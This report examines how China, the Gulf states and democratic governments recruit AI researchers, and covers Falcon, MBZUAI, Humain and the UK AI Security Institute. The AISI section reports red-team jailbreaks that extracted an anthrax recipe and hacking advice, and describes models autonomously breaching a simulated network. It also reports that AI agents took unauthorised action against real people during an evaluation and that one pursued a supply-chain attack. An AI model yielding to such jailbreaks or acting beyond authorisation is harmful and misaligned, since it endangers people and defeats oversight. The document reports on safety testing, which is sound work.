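Researchers of Chinese origin have also faced suspicion. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the US government had racially profiled them. Some engineers said US customs officers had searched their phones and laptops, and others felt their careers had stalled. The South China Morning Post found that scientists who left the United States and Britain in 2026 often mentioned a lack of funding or a lack of opportunities for Chinese academics to lead projects.

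*China in Transition*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, lists social status, cultural identity and the feeling of taking part in national development among China's attractions besides salary. Jiang called returning to China a "natural choice". Researchers can now also do leading AI work there without living far from their families or working in a second language, which was much harder ten years ago.

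Two sources told Reuters that many Chinese chip experts abroad were wary of returning because of the political environment and China's weaker position in chip development. One source said the experts had "no idea if the programs could change overnight". A person familiar with the matter said keeping a job abroad was appealing because it was "safer to have one foot in China, one foot out".

Push factors alone do not seem to make many researchers leave, since most of those Sheehan and Zhuang tracked stayed in the United States despite these pressures. The recent cuts to US science funding could still lead more to leave, particularly young researchers who have not settled anywhere yet.

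### Does China attract researchers without Chinese ties?

China attracts few senior AI researchers. *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) described three goals of Chinese policy: to improve education at home, to attract overseas Chinese talent and to attract foreigners. In AI, China has had the least success in attracting foreigners.

The 30-to-1 ratio in the Carnegie data implies that, among more than 10,000 researchers, only about 50 had an American first degree and worked in China. Some of those 50 probably grew up in China and went to the United States for university. IANS concluded that Beijing's efforts to make its AI sector more international had brought limited success.

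Yaghi's move got so much attention partly because it was unusual. Until then, Times Higher Education noted, most scientists who moved from West to East were Chinese scientists going home. Even Yaghi had long-standing links to Tsinghua and many Chinese former students.

The K visa is too new to have had much effect on the 2025 figures. It also can't do much to help with language, schools for children or a partner's career, which are all harder for a foreigner with no friends in Beijing than for a returnee.

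### Do private firms attract more frontier-model experience?

Private Chinese firms have probably recruited more researchers from companies that train frontier models than state institutions have. In early 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui directly from Google DeepMind, where he was a vice-president, to lead research in its AI model team. In December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, who had come directly from OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist.

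Moonshot differs slightly because its founder, Yang Zhilin, came from academic research. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the company has raised more than $1 billion and that many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models or other open Chinese models.

By contrast, Zhu, Yaghi and Ling Haibin all came to their new posts from universities. Journalists noticed these cases, but a less famous engineer could join a state institute without press coverage. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who knows how to manage very large training runs needs thousands of chips and a big team to use that skill. Large companies have both and can also offer shares.

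Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, also described companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as part of a "formidable" AI industry that draws people to China, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). A Financial Times writer argues in CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley.

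The state is still involved in private hiring. One headhunter's advertisement for Qiming sought 5,000 overseas researchers for Chinese companies, so public money can support a recruit at a private firm. State universities also trained many of the people these firms hire. Yang and Yao both studied at Tsinghua, and *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (The Wire China, 2026) calls the university one of the main engines of the country's AI talent boom.

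China's domestic supply of researchers limits how much recruitment from abroad matters. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the Hoover Institution's argument that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the US talent gap with China. China is winning back researchers who spent years in American institutions, but many others, including more than half of those at DeepSeek, never left, so no talent programme had to bring them home.

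## How do the Gulf states acquire AI researchers and their knowledge?

The Gulf states hire researchers, open laboratories where researchers already live, arrange for foreign AI companies to teach their staff, and buy shares in private labs. Hiring and overseas laboratories have produced good open models. The teaching partnerships are newer and have produced little so far. The shares have brought profits and business contacts but, as far as outsiders can tell, not much know-how.

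None of this has produced a frontier model. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, told Martin (2026) for *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* that he doubted anyone in the Middle East could yet claim to have built one.

### TII and the Falcon team

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi had foreign help with language models from the start. In December 2021 it signed an agreement with LightOn, a French start-up, to build a large Arabic model. TII (2021) announced that it would use LightOn's know-how to develop its own expertise.

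Work on the software for the Falcon models began in August 2022, and training began that December. The largest, Falcon-180B, has 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), who developed the model themselves, ranked it among the world's three best language models.

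Their paper credits Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from raw text. Launay also led the project with Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah. Within a year of the end of training, Pannier, Launay and Hesslow had left, worked at the AI company Hugging Face and founded Adaptive, a start-up in Paris. Adaptive announced $20 million in funding in March 2024, as Kahn (2024) reported in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup*.

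It is not even clear that TII had hired them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic et al., 2023) listed five of its nine authors, including all three Adaptive founders, as LightOn staff in June 2023. The Falcon paper that November gave TII as everyone's address. They may have changed employers in between, or the later paper may have used one address for the whole team. Either way, people who came from a foreign company did much of the core work, and TII could not keep them.

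TII did keep the models, the Falcon name and most of the data. The team had published only 600 billion tokens of a web dataset of about 5 trillion. TII presumably also kept the training software and employees who had worked beside the founders for a year or more. It is harder to know how much tacit knowledge those employees picked up, but the institute's later models give some idea.

TII released Falcon Arabic and Falcon H1 in May 2025 (The National, 2025) and two more language models in January 2026 (TII, *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*, 2026). One of the January models, Falcon-H1R, has 7 billion parameters, but *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that it matches or beats models two to seven times larger on reasoning tests. In May 2026 TII launched Falcon Perception, a model with about 600 million parameters that finds objects in images (TII, 2026).

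So the institute can still train good models without the Adaptive founders. But Falcon-H1R is about one twenty-sixth the size of Falcon-180B. TII may have lost the people who knew how to manage its largest training run, but its releases are also consistent with a decision that small models were a better use of its money, since competing at the top had become far more expensive by 2026.

Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah, has recruited in the usual academic way. In 2021 it hired Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, to direct its AI initiative. Like the Chinese universities, KAUST can offer a professor a laboratory and students rather than a contract to build one model.

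### MBZUAI's laboratory in Silicon Valley

MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, where many of the researchers it wanted already lived. It added the site to those in Paris and Abu Dhabi when it launched its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. Eric Xing, the university's president, said the move meant "accessing a talent pool that understands how to scale research" (MBZUAI, 2025).

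But engineers who can join MBZUAI without leaving California can just as easily move to a neighbouring company. They also have to pass their knowledge to Abu Dhabi through shared code, calls and visits. MBZUAI did not explain at the launch how the three sites would divide the work, so it is hard to judge how much of it reaches the Emirates.

The institute's best-known releases are two versions of K2 Think, a system that works through a problem in steps before answering. MBZUAI built the 2025 version on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter system released in January 2026, uses the institute's own base model. MBZUAI released V2 with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the American chipmaker Cerebras.

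Many "open" models are released only as weights, so others can run and adapt them but cannot rebuild them. MBZUAI (2026) describes K2 Think V2 as its first reasoning system that is open from end to end. Outsiders can get the training data, copies of the model saved during training, the recipes for later training stages and the evaluations. With enough compute, they could repeat the whole process and check the results.

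That makes K2 Think V2 more open than Falcon-180B, whose developers published the weights, a detailed paper and a small part of the data. It is far more open than anything from OpenAI or Anthropic, but less capable than their best models. MBZUAI calls the base model "frontier-class", but it compared K2 Think V2 with other open-source reasoning systems, which is an easier test.

This laboratory is the Gulf's most successful way of getting access to experienced researchers, judging by what it has released. The UAE has a model that it controls and can inspect, but it doesn't have exclusive use of the knowledge behind the model because the university shares much of that knowledge freely.

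### Humain's partnerships

Amin told Martin that the two big constraints on building a frontier model are access to researchers with enough know-how and access to large amounts of compute. Humain is short of both. It used about 4,000 chips for ALLaM, its Arabic language model, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. Falcon's developers rented about as many chips as Humain used, but in 2023, when that number was less of a limitation.

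Humain also got some of its knowledge from other parts of the Saudi state. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) reports that it took over the ALLaM model from the Saudi Data and AI Authority and later merged with Aramco's AI arm. Amin said that building ALLaM had taught his team how the transformer works, the basic design behind most language models. That knowledge is useful, but Google researchers published the design in 2017. Humain lacks experience of very large training runs.

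Humain partnered with Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open models. Amin said the relationship "continues to educate my own team" about how to tune and improve ALLaM. Humain has also announced an agreement with the French company Mistral. In July 2026 it agreed with Cohere, a Canadian company, to build AI infrastructure and develop models for businesses and governments, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026).

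A partnership has a legal advantage over hiring people away because the company that owns the know-how agrees to share it, whereas a new employee who shares it may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the company also decides what to teach, and has good reason to withhold its most valuable methods.

TII's agreement with LightOn had much the same purpose as Humain's with Reflection AI. A strong model followed, but LightOn's staff did much of the difficult work, and some of them then left. The same could happen to Humain. A better version of ALLaM would not prove that Humain's own staff had learned to build the next one. A fairer test would be whether they could build it after Reflection AI had left.

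More data centres will not automatically solve Humain's shortage of compute either. Amin said that the company's entire capacity "is sold before it's deployed". Humain's own researchers cannot use capacity that has already been sold to customers.

For now, Humain relies on models that other companies have published. Amin wants Humain to be a marketplace for open models that stays neutral between the United States and China. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that Humain built one of its platforms on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

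### Shares in private labs

Humain's $3 billion bought 1.2% of xAI, but the merger with SpaceX reduced the stake to 0.24%, according to Alexander. Amin nevertheless called Humain "a significant minority shareholder" in xAI, according to Arab News' *PIF’s Humain invests $3bn in Elon Musk’s xAI prior to SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

A minority shareholder gets a share of any profits and usually some votes. Anything more depends on the contract:

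- **People.** Owning shares gives an investor no claim on the company's staff. The investor may meet senior researchers and could later try to hire them, but so could any other employer.
- **Information.** Large investors in private companies often negotiate the right to see regular financial reports. Those reports do not normally include model weights or training code.
- **Decisions.** Some investors get a board seat, or an observer who can attend meetings but not vote. Others can block a few major decisions, such as issuing new shares that outrank theirs.

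The announcement of Humain's investment, as Arab News reported it, mentioned no board seat or special access to information. PIF, Humain's majority owner, has disclosed a much larger SpaceX stake of $26 billion (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*), but even that does not threaten Musk's control.

Humain's access to xAI comes from their joint 500-megawatt project, which also brings xAI's Grok models to Saudi Arabia. The companies announced the project in November 2025, before Humain invested in xAI, so the investment can't have created the relationship, though it may have strengthened it.

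Other Gulf funds have bought stakes in most of the leading American labs. In March 2024 Abu Dhabi's Mubadala paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic that had belonged to FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange. MGX, an investment company that G42 and Mubadala set up, invested in OpenAI in October 2024. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority later invested in Anthropic.

The Anthropic investments suggest that an investment can bring influence even without voting rights. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had once objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries. Alexander reports that in 2025 he told staff it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without the Middle East's capital. The investments transferred no know-how, but the prospect of Gulf money helped to change Anthropic's policy.

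Humain now wants to use its investments to attract people more directly. It is planning a venture capital fund, possibly larger than $10 billion, for companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the country. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates called the approach "industrial policy in a venture wrapper" (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*).

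Most start-ups will probably find it easier to rent Saudi compute than to persuade their engineers to move to Riyadh. Luma AI, a video-generation company in which Humain is a major investor, has said new chips in Saudi Arabia would let it run some of its computing there. A fund on these terms could fill data centres without bringing in many researchers.

### Why the Gulf states want their own AI researchers

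The oldest motive is economic, as Gulf governments want income that does not depend on oil and gas. They also have money, land and cheap energy for data centres. Alexander argues that AI also suits their labour markets, because foreigners hold most private-sector jobs and would suffer much of the harm if AI replaced workers.

Fear of losing access to American models is a newer motive. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. When Martin asked Amin what such interruptions meant for Humain, Amin said open models would protect it in the short term "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". A government that holds a model's weights and has its own chips can keep using the model after a foreign supplier cuts it off, but to improve the model it also needs people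 who understand it.

These programmes all began before the June withdrawals. MBZUAI dates from 2019, Falcon from 2022 and Humain from May 2025. At most, the withdrawals gave governments another reason to continue.

### Pay and residence

Good public figures on what Gulf labs pay senior AI researchers are hard to find. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia taxes salaries, so researchers keep more of the same salary there than in California or Paris. American citizens benefit less, since they still owe US tax on much of a large salary earned abroad. Researchers at MBZUAI's site in Sunnyvale, California, don't get this advantage.

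Both countries also offer long-term residence that does not depend on keeping a particular job. Losing a job in the Gulf has usually meant having to leave the country, but a researcher with the UAE's version, the Golden Visa, can resign or start a company and stay. A UAE government programme aims to attract 100,000 coders and offer them Golden Visas.

The available figures suggest that the Gulf is attracting AI workers. Alexander cites Boston Consulting Group's count of 208,000 international moves, of which the UAE received 6% (about 12,500) and Saudi Arabia about 3%. Saudi Arabia had more than three times as many arrivals as departures. These figures cover a much broader group than the people who could lead the training of a large model, and there could still be very few of them.

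The two governments are also training their own residents. Saudi Arabia passed its target of teaching AI skills to a million people within a year. *Humain targets Saudi Arabia's AI skills gap with hands-on training* (Alhamawi, November 2026) describes Humain's own effort. Such courses can produce many capable users of AI, but they are unlikely to produce anyone who could replace Launay or Pannier soon.

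### War and tighter Saudi budgets

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon had to move customers' work to other regions.

There are no good public figures yet on how the war has affected recruitment. The Boston Consulting Group data come from the end of 2025, so they show the Gulf's appeal before the war. Amin said that demand for Humain's data centres had not slowed and that the company was strengthening their defences. But that demand may be a poor guide to recruitment, because customers can move their computing elsewhere after an attack, while researchers who live nearby have to consider their families' safety. The war has probably made the UAE's laboratories in Paris and Sunnyvale more useful, because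 they can employ people who would not move to Abu Dhabi now.

Money is tighter in Saudi Arabia as well. PIF has told the companies it owns to depend less on state funds, according to Hancock. Amin wants outsiders to provide 70% of Humain's financing and hopes to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

Researchers' salaries would be small compared with the cost of Humain's data centres. Amin put the industry's average cost of building data centres at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, so Humain's planned 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion. Paying 200 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $200 million a year, less than 1% of that sum. Humain could afford those salaries, so budget limits are more likely to hurt recruitment by delaying the compute that would make the jobs attractive, or by making Humain sell even more of it to customers.

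### Ties to China and promises to Washington

American critics worry that Gulf companies could give China access to technology that the United States will not sell to it directly. Much of the concern has been about G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, founded in 2018. G42 had several Chinese partners in its early years, but in late 2023 it decided to cut back those ties. It removed Huawei equipment from its data centres and sold its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

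The US government approved exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to both G42 and Humain in November 2025, and relaxed the rules for the UAE further in July 2026. G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence, but it must become American-owned within nine months to keep that right (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). G42's executives have held early talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. Abu Dhabi would then give up control of its best-known AI company to keep G42's licence-free access to chips.

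Critics fear that Chinese customers could still rent G42's computing power. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about its security risks. It also reports that MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment. Both governments deny that such dealings influenced chip exports. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's subsidiary Core42, called some of the criticism inaccurate and argued that the new status would improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

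Humain has promised the United States that it will not let Chinese companies train frontier models on its chips. Amin said the agreement still allows Humain to run Chinese open models for its customers. Running a published model gives its Chinese developer no extra computing power for training. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot check what else the agreement permits.

These promises mostly concern chips, data centres and ownership. The known commitments do not cover what researchers at G42 or Humain have learned, whom they work with or where they go next. In 2023, for example, KAUST developed an Arabic model called AceGPT with researchers in Shenzhen. This was an ordinary academic collaboration, which chip rules would be poorly suited to supervise.

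Some of the state institutes also work on military or security technology. According to Amazon, TII's ten research centres include ones for cryptography and directed energy (lasers and similar systems). The same government body therefore employs both language researchers and weapons scientists, though this does not mean the language researchers work on weapons.

### Are the Gulf's labs a special case?

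Supporters of closer ties with the Gulf see its labs as part of an American-led system. The labs depend on American chips, work with American companies and have accepted conditions that a Chinese lab never would. Daniel Benaim, a former US diplomat responsible for the region, argues that Gulf companies can bring American technology to parts of Africa and Asia where US firms rarely go. If American researchers and companies refused to work with these labs, the Gulf states would have more reason to turn to China.

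The labs' openness supports this view, since a researcher who moves from a secretive San Francisco company to MBZUAI may well publish more about their work.

But publishing models openly makes promises about China less relevant. A Chinese lab can download K2 Think V2, its data and its training recipe without breaking any agreement or contacting anyone in Abu Dhabi. This is a small concern while the models are well behind the best ones, because Chinese developers can already approach or match the best. It would be a bigger concern if a Gulf lab reached the frontier and kept publishing everything.

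The Gulf's labs might not keep publishing. A lab that is behind gains users and attention by giving its models away, and has few secrets worth protecting. Several American companies published much more before their models became valuable. The Gulf's labs have not yet had to choose between publishing their work and protecting valuable models.

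## What happens when researchers join government bodies in democracies?

A researcher who leaves OpenAI for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also moved to a state-linked lab, since the government owns and funds AISI. But AISI tests companies' frontier models rather than building its own to compete with them, so that ministers and the public don't have to rely on what the companies say about their own products.

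AISI has recruited well, obtained early access to leading models and published results that outsiders could not otherwise have checked, but it cannot compel companies to do anything. The US equivalent has far less money and has struggled to keep a director.

### Whom has AISI hired?

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November.

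Several of AISI's leaders came from those companies. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer in 2024, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in May 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, where he had been chief AI officer. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard.

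The AI Security Institute (AISI) took on 23 researchers in its first few months and had a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024, according to its progress reports. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, a net gain of about 35 a year. That is close to the rough estimate of 30 NeurIPS authors a year who return from the United States to Chinese state universities. Democracies are therefore recruiting on a similar scale, although the two groups are not alike and AISI's totals do not separate people who came from frontier labs.

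### Pay and working conditions

The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 ($195,000) a year. Many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call the job a government "tour of duty".

AISI could not afford to match the companies' pay. Its budget is £66 million a year. Paying 100 technical staff the maximum salary of £145,000 would cost £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. Paying them $2 million each would cost about £150 million, more than twice the budget.

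AISI also competes for researchers by letting them test unreleased models from several rival companies, which no job at a single company offers. They get priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. AISI describes itself as a start-up inside government, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wants to hire already live.

### What access does AISI have?

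Companies voluntarily let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models. AISI says the British government has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. A separate partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications.

This has given AISI access that other governments lack. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

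Accounts conflict on how much AISI learns about how companies build their models. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies explain their general methods and safety measures but not the details of training. For example, AISI has tested the systems that some companies use to monitor AI agents internally.

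### What have its staff found?

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one session that The New York Times watched, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax. The team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. In another test, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI reports such weaknesses to the model's developer, which tries to fix them and tells AISI what it has done.

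The most striking result came in December 2026, after AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, explains that the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way in.

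Two OpenAI models could. The figures below are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

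If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen before in its simulations. In April, Mythos was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who now runs the institute, said it had expected the harder network "to hold for a lot longer".

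The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. So the result is good evidence of what the model can do, but not good evidence that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a well-defended company.

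These tests have also become dangerous to run. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. A later analysis examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or suppliers that others depend on. AISI has since made its testing more secure but says there is more to do. It therefore needs engineers who can contain capable models, in addition to researchers who can test them.

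### The US centre

The United States had a similar body, the AI Safety Institute, until the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation". By March 2026 its focus areas included spreading AI through the US economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it. In late 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

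In December 2025 the centre invited AI experts to join as federal employees, guest researchers or partners from non-profit organisations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. This gives it several ways to work with people who don't want a permanent government job. But its budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. That would pay for about 50 people at AISI's top ordinary salary, with nothing left for computing or offices.

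Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being hired (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned three months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

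The centre can still do technical work. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. But by August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political advisers could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

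In Britain, as in the United States, some AI researchers work closely with the head of government. Leung advised the British prime minister while working at AISI, and in September 2026 became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November, just as he proposed an international compact on AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The clearer difference is that AISI still publishes many of its results, although it shares some research only with certain agencies and companies.

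However, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

### Schemes to build AI and attract scientists

Other public programmes in democracies try to increase AI research or the number of AI companies, and have little to do with oversight. Britain's Sovereign AI unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, compared with the £360 million the government has committed to AISI. A researcher who joins one of those companies may build systems that AISI later tests.

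Most talent schemes are broader still, and mainly help universities and research institutes hire scientists from abroad. Four of the largest date from 2025:

| Scheme | Money | Recruitment target |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Europe for Science (EU) | €500 million for 2025–27 | No overall number |
| Global Talent Fund (UK) | £54 million over five years | 60–80 people, including team members |
| Canada's talent strategy | C$1.7 billion over more than a decade | More than 1,000 researchers |
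| Japan's research package | ¥100 billion | No overall number |

The British scheme comes to roughly £675,000 to £900,000 per person and the Canadian one to up to C$1.7 million, but much of this pays for laboratories and research costs. None of the four schemes set an overall target for AI researchers, and the recruitment targets don't show how many people have arrived. Adding these sums together would not give the total spent on AI talent.

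Some older schemes are specific to AI. Germany created up to 30 additional Humboldt professorships for AI, each worth up to €5 million over five years. Canada's CIFAR AI Chairs programme supports more than 100 researchers and helped bring some of them from abroad. These programmes can strengthen a country's universities, but like the Chinese university chairs, they mostly attract academics, few of whom will have trained a frontier model.

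### Does hiring from labs strengthen governance?

Hiring staff from AI companies probably does help a government testing body, but there is better evidence for the value of funding the body well. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its label for the most dangerous level, before AISI's December test. Without AISI, outsiders would have had only the company's word for it. But SpecterOps helped AISI build the network for the test, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, so former lab employees provided only part of the expertise.

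Former lab employees may also help AISI get access to unreleased models, since companies might be more willing to share them with people they know. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. It had already recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, but had not yet announced Leung's appointment as chief technology officer. Sunak had also discussed AI's risks with the companies' chief executives by then, and his support may have mattered more than anyone's previous job.

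Companies have fixed weaknesses that AISI found, but it is harder to tell whether its findings change their other decisions, such as when to release a model. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released it within days. AISI published its results on 1 December, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. The test therefore informed the public response, but there is no public sign that it delayed the release.

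Comparing Britain with the United States doesn't settle the question either, because the US centre has a smaller budget, a different mission and no permanent director, any of which could explain its weaker record. Burns might have brought useful experience from two frontier labs, but was replaced before starting.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite lower salaries. AISI's growth is so far a good answer to critics who cite the pay gap as a reason to doubt that governments can keep up. The gap could still decide who stays, especially when someone with a mortgage gets an offer worth ten times as much.

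A related worry is that researchers may not stay long. A "tour of duty" is temporary, and it is too early to tell how long people will remain at an institute that is only three years old. But some turnover is useful, because knowledge of how labs work goes out of date quickly and new arrivals can refresh it. AISI has also published its testing software, so some of what its staff learn stays in use after they leave.

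A more awkward problem is that officials may return to industry. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it, and may know about unpublished weaknesses in a competitor's model. British civil servants are subject to rules on jobs they take after leaving, which can include waiting periods. AISI's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. He gave up a large gain, as Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for about $900 billion by May 2026. But selling shares doesn't stop an official from favoring a company they hope to work for. On the other hand, an evaluator who goes back to a company may improve its safety work.

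The most serious objection is that government bodies depend on the labs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal right to access the models it tests and that its way of working is under threat. A company that dislikes a report could give AISI less time with the next model, or none. But AISI has found faults in every leading model, which suggests that this dependence has not made it timid. Companies also benefit from cooperating, including through free expert testing and credible support for their safety claims. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the American centre more money.

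AISI can test open-weight models without permission. In 2026 it found that recent ones performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But it needs AI companies' cooperation to see their most capable closed models before the public does, and better recruitment cannot replace a law requiring companies to provide that access.

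## What knowledge does a researcher take along, and how much does it matter?

A senior researcher from a leading lab might bring know-how worth about as much as tripling the new employer's compute. This estimate is rough and probably generous, since it assumes the recruit knows everything the old lab learned in the previous six months. Such a gain would help a lab already near the frontier but do little for one with one-fiftieth of the leader's chips.

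Some methods are worth far more than others, because a lab without them can't get the same results no matter how many chips it buys. But rivals have sometimes reproduced a method within months of learning that it works. DeepSeek also built strong models even though more than half of its team seem never to have worked or studied abroad.

### What can a recruit bring?

Published skill is the mathematics, programming and standard methods that anyone can learn from papers, textbooks and open code. Universities teach it to many students, so a lab rarely needs to recruit a famous researcher to get it.

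Researchers take along their judgment about what will work, which they develop by running experiments, many of which lead nowhere. Labs seldom publish their failures, so a recruit who remembers them can save a new employer from repeating them.

Confidential methods are techniques the old employer has not published, such as its mix of training data or the settings that keep a very large training run stable. A researcher will remember many of these but usually has a duty not to disclose them. These methods can be hard to tell apart from judgment. An engineer who warns new colleagues that an idea won't work at scale may be drawing on years of experience or revealing the result of one secret experiment.

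A well-known researcher can also attract colleagues, including people who would not have considered the new employer otherwise.

A lab could try to get some of this without hiring anyone:

| What the recruit brings | Can a paper replace it? | Can a stolen file replace it? | Can distillation replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published skill | Yes, with time to study | Not needed | Not needed |
| Judgment | Rarely | Partly, if the file records failed experiments | No |
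| Confidential methods | Only after someone publishes them | Mostly | It copies some of the results, but not the methods |
| Ability to attract colleagues | No | No | No |

Even a lab that stole a model's weights would still need people with judgment to build a better one.

### Tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design

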